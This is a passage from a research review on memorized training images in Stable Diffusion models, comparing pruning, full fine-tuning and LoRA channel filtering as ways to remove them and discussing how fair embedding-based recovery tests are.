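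NeMo found neurons in only four of the seven layers it searched, while Wanda found weights in every layer it searched. This difference is weak evidence about locality because NeMo searches value layers and Wanda searches feedforward layers, so the two could never select the same weights.

### Training the whole network

Because pruning had failed, Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned all of the U-Net's weights. They trained the network so that embeddings that had triggered a memorized image would produce similar pictures instead of copies. They also included ordinary training images to preserve the network's general abilities.

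After five rounds of training, other embeddings brought back only 2% of the memorized images in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6% in version 2.0. In version 1.4, FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. Further training on unrelated images left the rate at 3%.

The team concludes that removing an image requires changes throughout the model, and reports that fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, which add a small trainable update to existing weight matrices, did not work. But a low-rank update can change every weight in a matrix, so its failure is not evidence about whether an image is stored in a small part of the weights. Training all the weights was not enough by itself either, since SISS, an earlier method that also fine-tunes the whole U-Net, left 39% of the images recoverable. The variety of embeddings used in training may therefore matter as much as the number of weights that change.

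### Whether unusual embeddings are a fair test

Pruning may be useful protection for a hosted service that accepts only text prompts, since its users cannot supply arbitrary embeddings. The embeddings that brought images back had no clear relation to natural prompts, and an existing attack restricted to actual text recovered no images after either kind of pruning. However, anyone who downloads the weights can bypass the text encoder. A person who wants an image deleted may also care whether the model still contains it.

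The test is fair for the scientific question to the extent that memorized images are much easier to recover than others. Evidence that doesn't involve unusual embeddings would be better. López Amado and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could restore missing parts of some memorized images without a caption. Repeating their test on a pruned model would show whether those images survive pruning, though it would work only for images that the original model can restore without a caption.

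The evidence against locality may still allow for a modified version of the shared subspace. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that Wanda's weight selections agreed about as much for one image as they did across different memorized images, as expected if Wanda picks weights involved in copying generally. Such weights could help a caption trigger a copy while the image itself is stored more widely. The team also compared weights only in the layers that the pruning methods target, so the image could be stored elsewhere, such as in self-attention. But when they extended the comparison to all of the U-Net's layers, activations varied in much the same way.

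### Filtering directions instead of weights

Information can be concentrated in a few directions even if it is spread over every individual weight. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, tested this idea on LoRAs, the low-rank adapters that people share online to add a style or character to a model. Singular value decomposition splits a LoRA's update into channels, each with an input direction $v_i$ and an output direction $u_i$. They scored each channel by its alignment with the main directions of the original weight matrix:

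$$a_i = \|P_L u_i\|^2\,\|P_R v_i\|^2$$

$P_L$ and $P_R$ project onto the top $K$ output and input directions of the original matrix. A random channel in an $m \times n$ matrix has an expected score of $K^2/(mn)$, which is 0.09 for $K=300$ and a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. A channel with squared projections of 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.30 and passes, while one with 0.2 and 0.3 scores 0.06 and does not.

Yu and colleagues trained LoRAs on data in which 50 images appeared 50 times each, to produce strong memorization. Keeping only the channels above the random level reduced memorization to about that of the original model, while keeping only those below it preserved the memorization and made the pictures worse. In the main tests, the filter lowered SSCD from 0.93 to 0.44 for celebrity faces in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 0.84 to 0.67 in SDXL.

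This is evidence for a kind of locality that a search for single neurons or weights would miss. But the filter separates memorized content in general from useful adaptation, so it doesn't locate any particular image. It also relies on comparing an update with the model it modifies, and a model trained from scratch has no earlier version. Yu and colleagues report no test with other text embeddings, which might still recover the filtered images.

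### Dependence on an old model

Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 because it has the only large public set of captions known to trigger copies. Hintersdorf and colleagues looked for such captions in Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd and found no properly memorized ones, though later studies found some for version 2.0. When Lian and colleagues tried the 500 Stable Diffusion 1.4 captions on Stable Diffusion 3, only 32 gave an SSCD score above 0.3, a much looser threshold than the usual 0.7. Those captions were selected for the older model, so newer models may have memorized other images that nobody has looked for. Kim and No note that researchers have not systematically examined memorization in Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.

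The location of the trigger may also depend on details of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Kim and No found that copying in this version relies on the repeated end token in the padding. NeMo averages each neuron's activity over all text positions, including the padding, so it may favor neurons that respond to this token. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, text vectors change from block to block, so a caption's influence does not have to pass through a small, fixed set of value layers.
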